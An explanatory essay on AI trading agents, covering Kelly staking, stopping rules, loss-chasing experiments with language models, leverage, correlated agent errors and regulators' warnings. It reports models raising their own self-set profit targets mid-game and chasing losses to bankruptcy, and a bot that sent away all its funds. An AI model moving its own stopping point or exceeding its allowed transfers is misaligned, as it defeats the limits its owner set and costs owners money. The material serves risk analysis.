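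Applying the identity also requires some care, because fees shrink the bankroll however good the forecasts are. At half Kelly, the bankroll tests the average of the agent's estimate and the price, not the estimate itself. The multiplication is valid only when each price already reflects the earlier outcomes. If ten contracts depend on the price of oil and all lose, multiplying ten factors of 0.75 gives 0.06, although the agent may have made only one mistake.

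An agent can avoid the first two problems by keeping the score on paper. The score starts at 1. After each forecast settles, the agent multiplies the score by p/q if the event happened and by (1 − p)/(1 − q) if it did not. The agent can include forecasts it never bet on, provided it recorded its estimate and the price beforehand. Shafer likewise allows play money, as long as the bettor declares the bet before seeing the outcome. Contracts that depend on the same thing should count as one forecast.

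### A stopping rule

The simplest rule is to stop betting when the paper score falls to some fixed level, such as a tenth. If the agent's probabilities are correct, the average of 1/score stays at 1 however many forecasts it makes, by the same argument as for the reciprocal of the bankroll. The rule therefore has at most a 10% chance of ever stopping such an agent by mistake. This limit holds even if the owner checks the score after every bet, whereas repeating an ordinary significance test after every result raises the rate of false alarms.

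The table gives the figures for several stopping levels in the running example. The last two columns assume that the market is right.

| Stop when the score reaches | Highest chance of stopping an agent that is right | Chance left for the agent's model, from even odds | Bets needed on average | Money lost by then at quarter Kelly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50% | 33% | about 15 | 4% |
| 1/5 | 20% | 17% | about 36 | 10% |
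| 1/10 | 10% | 9% | about 51 | 14% |
| 1/20 | 5% | 5% | about 66 | 17% |

An agent that stakes full Kelly has to lose 90% of its money to get 10 to 1 evidence against its own estimates. The paper score doesn't depend on the stakes, so at quarter Kelly the agent gets the same evidence from the same outcomes and loses only about 14%. It could also bet pennies until it had a record. This is another reason to start with small stakes, apart from the owner's dislike of risk.

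On average, the rule costs an agent whose estimates were right little. At least 90% of such agents are still betting at any time, so with full Kelly stakes their average growth rate is at least 90% of the maximum, or 4.1% per bet instead of 4.6%. The entire cost falls on the unlucky agents that stop by mistake. Such an agent would typically have multiplied its remaining money almost a hundredfold over the next 100 bets if it had kept betting.

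The owner should measure the fall from the starting level, not from the latest peak. Even a correct agent's score will eventually drop to a tenth of some earlier peak if it keeps betting, so a rule based on peaks has a long-run false-alarm rate of 100%. Such a rule may still be a reasonable way to limit losses, but triggering it isn't 10-to-1 evidence that the model is wrong.

The number of bets needed rises steeply as the claimed edge shrinks. If the agent estimates 43% for contracts priced at 40 cents and the market is right, reaching a tenth takes about 1,250 bets instead of 51. An agent that claims only small edges can keep betting for years before its results refute its claim, and fees may use up its money first.

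### When a correct trader runs out of money

Stopping has a downside for markets too. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) explains how traders who are right can lose their funding just when the price is most wrong. In its first example, two contracts on German government bonds, initially assumed to be identical, trade at 240,000 marks in London and 245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys the London contract and sells the Frankfurt one, knowing that the prices must eventually meet. But if the Frankfurt price first rises to 250,000, the exchange there immediately demands 5,000 marks to cover the loss. A trader who cannot find the money has to close the position at a loss, although holding it was certain to pay off.

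Their main model adds investors, who supply the money but don't understand the strategy. In one example, an asset worth 100 million dollars trades at 90 million because some traders are too pessimistic. Specialists who know its value have put all 20 million dollars of their investors' money into it. Then the pessimism deepens and the price falls to about 76 million. The specialists' funds drop to 16.4 million, partly from the loss and partly because investors withdraw money. The specialists have to sell some of the asset, which pushes the price down further, even though the return from holding it to the end has risen from 11% to 31%.

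Shleifer and Vishny treat the clients' withdrawal as a rational response to uncertainty. The clients see only a loss, which might come from bad luck, a mispricing that has grown, or a specialist who is no good. Contracts that lock in the clients' money for a year or more would protect good and bad specialists equally. A follow-up study, *hedge funds signaling and optimal lockup*, finds that investors want compensation for the risk of being stuck with an unskilled manager, and that such contracts only partly solve the problem.

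An agent that pays in full for prediction market contracts, without borrowing, is safer than the bond trader because a price fall alone can't force it to sell before the event. Its owner can still force a sale by withdrawing the money or by setting a limit that automatically closes positions after a certain loss. Such a limit closes the position even when the agent's estimate is right and the price is wrong. In the model, the specialists protect themselves by keeping some cash if they think the chance of a further fall is above 35%. At 50%, they invest only 87% of their funds at first.

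An agent is sometimes right to hold a losing position, and its owner should allow for that. The case for holding is strongest if the agent wrote down a checkable reason before the price fell, that reason still holds, and the initial stake was small enough that nobody has to add money to keep the position open. A reason the agent gives only after the price has fallen deserves much less trust.

### Raising stakes to win back losses

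A Kelly bettor stakes fewer dollars after a loss, because the stake is a share of a smaller bankroll. Some gamblers do the opposite and double their stake after every loss until they win. On fairly priced 50-cent contracts, a gambler with 1,270 dollars who starts with 10 can afford seven losses in a row, since 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 + 320 + 640 = 1,270. The gambler gains 10 dollars in 127 out of 128 sequences of bets and loses all 1,270 in the other one, so the average profit is zero.

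An agent's record can mislead, because doubling the bet after each loss produces a success rate of over 99% with no skill. In the slides for his talk *Testing by Betting* (2020), Shafer warns that betting more when behind can create the appearance of success, so the bettor must fix the amount at risk at the outset. Measured that way, the gambler usually turns 1,270 dollars into 1,280, a betting score of only 1.008.

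People may also persist because they feel responsible for a bad decision, a tendency psychologists call escalation of commitment. In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, participants played a financial executive and chose which of two company divisions should get research money. After seeing the results, they divided a second, larger sum. Participants gave the most to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves.

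This well-known finding has not replicated reliably. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a replication record for the experiment, lists one attempt with mixed results and one that failed. In the failed attempt, *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (2021), 365 participants simply invested more in the more promising projects. Another attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

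### Do language models escalate?

Language models mostly cut their losses in the classic tests. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran Staw's task with OpenAI's o4-mini. After bad results, the model gave the failing division slightly less of the $20 million if it had chosen that division itself (an average of $4.65 million) than if a predecessor had ($5.18 million), the reverse of Staw's result. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports that money already spent had virtually no effect on whether gpt-oss-120B continued a failing project, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. That test was easy because the text explicitly described the project's prospects as poor and abandoning it as cheaper.

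Barkett and colleagues got a very different result when they changed the role. They told o4-mini that it was an executive who had championed one division for over two decades, was going through a divorce, had a child's college fees to pay, and owned stock options tied to that division. It then gave the declining division 69% of a 50-million-dollar budget on average. They read this as escalation under pressure, but the stock options give the executive a selfish reason to fund the division, so the model may just have played the part correctly. They also report that two models deciding as equals escalated in 99% of cases, but the averages in their table for this result contradict each other, so the figure needs replication before anyone relies on it.

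A hypothetical budget is very different from an agent's own history of searches and trades. Xiao and Yu (2026) tested a closer case in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*. They had agents answer questions about fictional people and organisations by searching a small set of documents. Some agents started with a record of ten unproductive searches, others with an equally long record of neutral searches. They then measured how often each agent switched to a productive line of search.

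The dead-end record reduced switching by 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, 15 points for Claude Opus 5 and 5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, and made no difference for MiniMax M2.5. All the models except Qwen still changed direction in most cases. Describing the searches as another assistant's rather than the agent's own made no detectable difference, which is evidence against pride or commitment as the cause. So asking a second agent to review a losing position may not help much if it reads the first agent's notes.

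In another test, Xiao and Yu added a wrong suggestion to the question by having the user say they believed a certain answer but weren't sure, and ask the agent to check. This lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, mainly because its searches found less of the evidence against the suggestion. It had no detectable effect on Claude Opus 5. Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30 points but lowered MiniMax's by 10, even though MiniMax then opened more of the opposing documents. An owner who wants a second opinion on a contract should therefore give a fresh agent only the question and the rules, not the current position, the earlier estimate or the price paid.

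Instructions can also make an agent persist with a losing strategy. Lopez-Lira (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, built a simulated stock market and assigned language models roles such as value investor, market maker or momentum trader, who follows price trends. The agents reacted to the market but kept to their assigned strategies even when these lost money, and they pursued profit only if instructed to. Some of the instructions were a single sentence long. This looks more like obedience than escalation, and it resembles the Claude run that followed its model in backing Burnley. An agent told only to "buy undervalued contracts" may therefore keep buying as it loses money, unless its owner also specifies when to stop.

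### The slot machine experiments

The strongest evidence of models chasing losses comes from games they should not have played, because the expected return was negative. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 dollars each to play a simulated slot machine. It paid three times the stake with a probability of 30%, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. In half of the games the stake was fixed at 10 dollars, and in the other half the model chose a stake from 5 to 100 dollars. The model could stop at any time. Each model played 3,200 games under 32 different prompts.

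With fixed stakes, between 0% and 3% of games ended in bankruptcy, depending on the model. When the models could choose their stakes, the range was 5% to 72%. Larger possible bets explain part of the gap, so Lee and colleagues also compared games with the same maximum bet. Three of the models had to bet the maximum every round in one arm and could bet any amount up to it in the other. On average, they still went bankrupt more often when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points.

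After a single loss, models that could choose their stakes raised the share of their balance that they bet by 58% on average. That figure overstates how much they chased losses, because the share rises even if the stake stays the same. Someone who bets 50 of 100 dollars, loses, and bets 50 again has doubled the share from 50% to 100%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the figure as a measure of exposure to risk.

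Lee and colleagues then tried to isolate the decision after a loss, using the small model LLaMA-3.1-8B. When the stake was fixed at 70 dollars, 2% of games ended in bankruptcy. That rose to 5% when the model chose its own stake once and had to keep it, and to 85% when it could choose again every round. They conclude that the bankruptcies come from being able to choose a new stake after losing. The comparison is imperfect, because a player who loses 70 of 100 dollars can't afford the same stake again, and in many of the fixed-stake games the model never bet at all.

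A more basic objection is that the games had a negative expected value, so the best decision was to stop immediately and every bet counted as a mistake. The results therefore can't show how the same models would behave with a real edge, where continuing after a loss may be correct. The models may also have taken the prompt as a request to play. An explicit instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed stakes in every model that received it, which supports this reading. The models, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were also small or old even by 2025 standards, so their bankruptcy rates are weak evidence about current models.

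The objection is weaker for an agent that is wrong about its edge. If it buys fairly priced contracts and pays fees, it is also playing a game with a negative expected value, but without knowing it. How much money it loses then depends on what it does after a loss.

In a related experiment, models chose between a safe exit and three losing gambles. Asking them to set their own profit target roughly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from 19% to 36%. In a quarter to about a third of those games, the model openly raised its target while playing. An agent that sets its own stopping point may do the same, so the owner should fix the stopping point before the first bet and enforce it in code the agent cannot edit.

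## How one agent's error becomes a large loss

An overconfident agent that nobody stops eventually runs out of money, a process economists call market selection. This helps people who rely on market prices, because traders with little money have little effect on those prices. But the agent's owner bears the losses, which can be far larger if the agent borrows, trades very fast or makes the same mistakes as other agents.

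### How markets take money from bad forecasters

Beygelzimer and colleagues worked out what happens when every trader stakes full Kelly. A trader with wealth w and estimate p then wants to hold

w(p − q) ÷ (q(1 − q))

A negative number of Yes contracts means the trader holds No contracts. Every Yes needs a matching No, so holdings must add up to zero across all traders. They do so only when the price equals the wealth-weighted average of the traders' estimates, which is also the price in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model.

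Suppose an agent that always estimates a 55% chance bets against a trader who always estimates 40%, and each starts with 1,000 dollars. The price starts at 47.5 cents. If the events happen 40% of the time, then after 50 events the agent has about 190 dollars, the trader has about 1,810, and the price has fallen to 41.4 cents. The price is more accurate, even though neither has changed their estimate, because most of the money now belongs to the trader who was right.

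Beygelzimer and colleagues also show that, over any series of events, such a market's total log score is at most ln(1/w) worse than that of a trader who started with a share w of the money. If the best forecaster starts with 1%, the gap is at most 4.6, which is less than 0.005 per event over 1,000 events.

Selection works more slowly when traders are cautious. In a simulation where everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly amount, wealth stayed more evenly spread and the price kept swinging. Small stakes protect an agent's owner, but they keep the agent's mistaken estimates in the price for longer.

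For the price to settle at the true probability, some trader must also estimate it correctly. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, show that if nobody has the correct estimate, the price moves towards whichever estimate is closest to the truth by the Kullback–Leibler measure. Suppose the true probability is 40% and two equally rich traders estimate 35% and 55%. The price starts at 45 cents, which is 5 cents too high, and ends near 35 cents, which is 5 cents too low.

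### When the overconfident trader survives

In Blume and Easley's model, traders also spend part of their wealth in each period. Their survival depends on

survival index = ln(share of wealth kept) − D(p*‖p),

and anyone whose index is below the highest one eventually vanishes from the market. When the true probability is 40%, an agent that estimates 55% has a divergence of 0.045. If it spends 0.1% of its wealth per period, its index is −0.046. A trader who knows the truth but spends 5% has an index of −0.051. The agent ends up with nearly all the money, and the price approaches 55 cents.

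An owner who keeps refilling the agent's account can have a similar effect on the price, at a high cost. Suppose the owner keeps the account at 1,000 dollars, adding money after losses and withdrawing it after wins. The agent buys contracts at 43.7 cents, including the fee and half the spread, because it estimates a 55% probability, but the true probability is 40%. At full Kelly it loses about 17 dollars per bet on average, or 1,700 dollars over 100 bets. Without refills, the owner could not have lost more than the first 1,000 dollars.

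Overconfidence can also be profitable. Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann argued in 1990 and 1991 that noise traders may earn more on average than careful ones. If shares return more than cash because they are risky, people who underestimate the risk will hold more shares and collect more of that extra return, though more of them may also go broke. An agent on a prediction market has little reason to expect the same benefit, because the average bet there loses money after fees.

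In 1997, Albert Kyle and Albert Wang described another way overconfidence can raise a trader's profit, which is by leading a competitor to trade less. Suppose the earlier contract costs 40 cents and is worth 55, and every 100 contracts bought raise the price by 1 cent. Two traders who know its value will each buy 500 and earn 25 dollars. If one wrongly values it at 58.75 cents and the other knows this, the overconfident trader buys 750 and earns 28 dollars, while the other cuts back to 375 and earns 14. If both are overconfident, each earns only about 16. An overconfident trader gains this advantage only if it has real information and its competitor buys less in response, and an agent on an anonymous exchange can't count on either.

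Markets can also fail to drive out traders with wrong beliefs because people can't bet on everything. *If You're So Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that correct beliefs help traders survive in complete markets, where they can bet on every possible outcome. This result may not hold in incomplete markets, which include all real ones.

### Leverage

An agent that pays in full for a prediction market contract can lose only what it paid. With leverage, a small error can cost nearly everything. If a position is k times the size of the account, the account's growth rate is roughly

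kμ − k²σ²/2,

where μ is the asset's average yearly return above the cost of borrowing and σ is the standard deviation of its returns. Growth is highest when k = μ/σ², which is the Kelly rule for this kind of bet.

Suppose μ is 6% and σ is 20%, so the best k is 1.5. An agent that expects a return of 18% would choose a k of 4.5. It overestimates the return by 12 percentage points a year, or about a twentieth of a point per trading day. The table shows what happens to $10,000 over five years, assuming the agent keeps k constant and the price never jumps.

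| Position as a multiple of the account (k) | Average final account | Median final account | Sudden price fall that would empty the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13,500 | $12,200 | 100% |
| 1.5 | $15,700 | $12,500 | 67% |
| 3 | $24,600 | $10,000 | 33% |
| 4.5 | $38,600 | $5,100 | 22% |
| 10 | $201,000 | $9 | 10% |

The agent's error typically costs it half its money, even though it bets in the right direction. The agent is also unlikely to notice the mistake in time, because it would need about 11 years of returns to tell an average return of 6% from one of 18% at two standard errors.

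Higher leverage can ruin an agent within days. Suppose a cryptocurrency typically moves 2.6% a day, with no trend. A position ten times the size of the account has about a 28% chance of losing the whole account within two weeks, and at twenty times the chance is about 60%. Agents in Alpha Arena were reportedly told to use leverage in this range. If the price drops 15% before the exchange can close a tenfold position, an agent with $10,000 loses $15,000, and its owner may owe the remaining $5,000.

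Forced sales can spread the loss to others. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) says that sales by hedge funds reducing their leverage contributed to a recent rise in French government bond yields. It warns that such sales could amplify market moves in a severe crisis.

The obvious remedy is to cap leverage and the size of each position. Suppose an owner lets the agent stake at most 5% of its bankroll on any event. In the running example, if the agent's 55% estimate is right, its bankroll grows by 1.7% per bet, before costs, instead of 4.6%. If the market is right, the agent loses 0.2% per bet instead of 4.5%. Assuming one of the two is right, the cap improves average growth unless the agent has at least a 60% chance of being the one that is right, and few agents have a record that would justify such confidence.

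*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a test of six AI agents trading shares, recommends setting limits on cash and exposure both in the prompt and in the account. Rules in the prompt changed how much the agents invested, but a limit in the account holds even if the agent ignores the prompt. An owner should limit positions before a fall and not rely on selling afterwards, because the agents in the test sold near the bottom of the 2020 crash and bought back late.

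Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015) argue in *A Case for Incomplete Markets* that market-wide borrowing limits and other restrictions on trading can make people better off when their beliefs differ. But a borrowing limit also stops a trader who is right from correcting a bad price.

### Losing money faster than anyone can react

On 1 August 2012, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million from 45 minutes of unwanted trading. A software fault rather than overconfidence caused the loss, but the case shows how much an automated system can lose before people stop it.

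*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, explains the fault. Knight was installing new code on eight servers that sent orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one and nobody checked. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched the old code on. The old code should have stopped after filling each customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the counter used to stop it, so the server kept sending orders and turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades.

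Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of 2 million dollars, but exceeding it did not block further orders. Staff had to watch the positions on a screen that didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight had bought 3.5 billion dollars of some shares and sold 3.15 billion dollars of others that it didn't own. At an even pace, that is about 2.5 million dollars per second, so a limit that blocked orders automatically would have taken effect within a second.

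An AI agent could make a similar mistake if it didn't notice that an order had gone through and kept sending it. Checking each order separately might not help, because Knight's trades averaged only about 100 shares. Knight also had a rule against orders priced too far from the market, but it didn't cover the 212 orders, which had arrived before the opening. The SEC faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the server with those entering it, a check that would have exposed the problem at once.

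The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls reasonably designed to block erroneous orders and orders that would take a customer's total over preset credit and capital limits. The broker's chief executive must certify the controls. Knight paid $12 million in the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule also covers orders that customers send through a broker's connection to the exchange, so it should stop some runaway agents. But it is not designed to stop customers from making bad investments with money they have, and it doesn't cover Kalshi's event contracts, which are not securities.

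An owner can limit the agent's total position and the number of orders it sends per hour. These limits can block a good trade when news breaks and the agent needs to act quickly. But for an agent that trades every few minutes, a limit of a few dozen orders per hour would block almost no good trades.

### When many agents make the same mistake

An owner might try to reduce risk by using several agents, or might expect other traders to correct one agent's error. Both protections are weaker if the agents tend to be wrong together. If each pair's errors have a correlation of r, then n agents are worth only

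n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. This is the earlier formula for averaging forecasts in another form, and as n grows the number approaches 1/r.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (June 2026) measured these correlations in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. They had small language models answer questions with two possible answers, and in some tests the models traded on the answers in a simulated market. Copies of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, which made ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent agents. Different models had a correlation of 0.40, which made ten models equivalent to about 2.2. A market of ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, no better than one copy alone (70.2%). Markets of 5, 20 and 40 copies also did no better than one copy.

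An owner who ignores the correlation between agents' errors will bet far too much. Suppose each agent is typically off by 8 points and the market by 2. If ten agents' errors were independent, their average would be off by only 2.5 points, and the owner should give it a weight of 38% and the market price 62%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.68, the average is off by 6.7 points and should get a weight of only 8%. An owner who wrongly assumed independence would stake nearly five times the right amount.

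Begin and colleagues trace much of the correlation to preference optimisation, a stage of training that makes a model favour the kinds of answers people prefer. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the correlation rose from 0.47 before this stage to 0.75 after it. The finding may not carry over fully to real markets, because the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions, which models are especially likely to share. Forecasters also tend to miss the same hard questions even when they reason independently, which raises the measured correlation.

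Evidence on stronger models is mixed. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that leading models in simulated markets often shared the same failure to correct prices, and that more capable models were more prone to this. But prices still moved closer to the true value as more AI agents took part. Shared errors may therefore matter most when the majority of agents are wrong.

Rules that force a sale when the price falls can also turn one sale into many. Suppose ten agents each hold 200 contracts bought at the current price of 40 cents, each will automatically sell if the price drops by 2 cents, and every 100 contracts sold lower the price by 1 cent. If one agent sells for an unrelated reason, the price falls to 38 cents. The other nine then sell too, and the price drops to 20 cents without any news about the event. A cap on the initial position does not cause this problem,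 because it never forces a sale.

Using different models reduces the correlation between their errors but can also reduce accuracy. If one model is typically off by 8 points, another by 12, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4, a plain average is typically off by 8.4 points, slightly worse than the better model alone. Begin and colleagues also gave copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. This lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without a detectable loss of accuracy. Making the copies' answers more random lowered the correlation about as much, but accuracy was 4 points lower, which could be chance. Even with different roles, ten agents were equivalent to only about two independent ones.

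### Human approval above a set size

A person can catch mistakes that a position limit allows, such as a misread contract. *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (Sury) reports that Bridgewater, a hedge fund company, already makes a portfolio manager sign off on any trade its AI system suggests. In *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026), professional traders say the risk of rogue agents will help keep people in their jobs for a while, although the traders have an obvious interest in that conclusion.

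For a small account, approving every trade may take more time than the trades are worth, so an owner might require approval only above a set amount. That amount should apply to the agent's total position in an event. If it applied to each order instead, an agent that needs approval above 500 dollars could place ten 400-dollar orders on the same event without asking.

The main drawback of requiring approval is delay. The agent that noticed the cut-off date for the US oil reserve figures had until the next day, so it could have waited, but an agent trading on an announcement usually can't. Approval does little good if the person sees only the agent's own explanation, which will probably sound convincing, so the request should also show the market price, the total already at risk on the event and the most the trade could lose.

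### Who pays when an agent makes a mistake

On 22 February 2026, a crypto trading bot called Lobstar Wilde tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and sent everything it had. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) puts the amount at about 250,000 dollars. That figure is the bot's own valuation of its crypto holdings, not a confirmed cash loss. An OpenAI employee had built the bot days earlier, funded it with 50,000 dollars and told it to "make no mistakes". The bot's forecasts did not cause the loss. A cap on each transfer, enforced outside the model, would have limited it.

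Customers of ordinary brokers have little protection from such mistakes. The Securities Investor Protection Corporation insures US investors for up to $500,000 in assets that go missing when a broker fails, but it doesn't cover bad investments or trades that an agent made against its owner's wishes.

Finder also reviewed the terms of companies that offer AI trading and found that they make customers bear the risk of investment decisions. Robinhood's customers assume all risk for their agents' trades, and the company says it doesn't supervise or audit the agents they connect. Public makes customers responsible for checking an agent's instructions before they switch it on. Coinbase warns that outputs may be wrong and holds customers responsible for their trading. These terms may not settle every legal dispute, for example if a broker's faulty software caused the trade.

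Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee sees unresolved questions about accountability, liability and compensation. To answer them in a particular case, firms would need to know which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what it had permission to do. The agent's owner should also keep a record of these details, because it may be the only way to show that the agent exceeded its instructions.

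Other traders can also lose money. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so some people who traded during those 45 minutes got worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones.

### What financial authorities have said

Officials worry mainly about many agents acting at once, and their warnings have become stronger. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but he named herding, where many traders make the same trades, as a possible risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In November 2026, Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and make it harder to find someone to trade with (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify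 market stress*).

Members of parliament accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait-and-see" approach, which the Bank disputed. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) describes the Bank's plans to test for herding. The Bank is working with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank on simulated markets in which AI agents manage portfolios.

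Sury reports that Alejandro Lopez-Lira warned European regulators in June 2025 that agents built on similar models could react to the same signals in the same way. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) notes that a year later, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents. *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* (Randall, 2026) reports that by August, the international Financial Stability Board, the US brokerage regulator FINRA and Canada's banking regulator had each named AI as a threat to financial stability. Some of their reasons, such as rising leverage among ordinary investors and weak cybersecurity, were not about trading agents.

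The warnings are mostly about what could happen as agents spread. In an October 2026 survey by the Bank and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, 46% of responding firms used agents that could act within set limits, but only 2% used agents with broad autonomy. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee still considers agent use limited in the most important parts of the financial system. In its November report, the Bank also says recent incidents show how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

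In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a person to check every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". Regulators might instead need something like a circuit breaker or kill switch that limits or stops trading across a whole market if faulty AI models cause a collapse. This could interrupt a chain of automatic sales, but it would also block people who need to sell and traders whose buying at the low price would have helped it recover.
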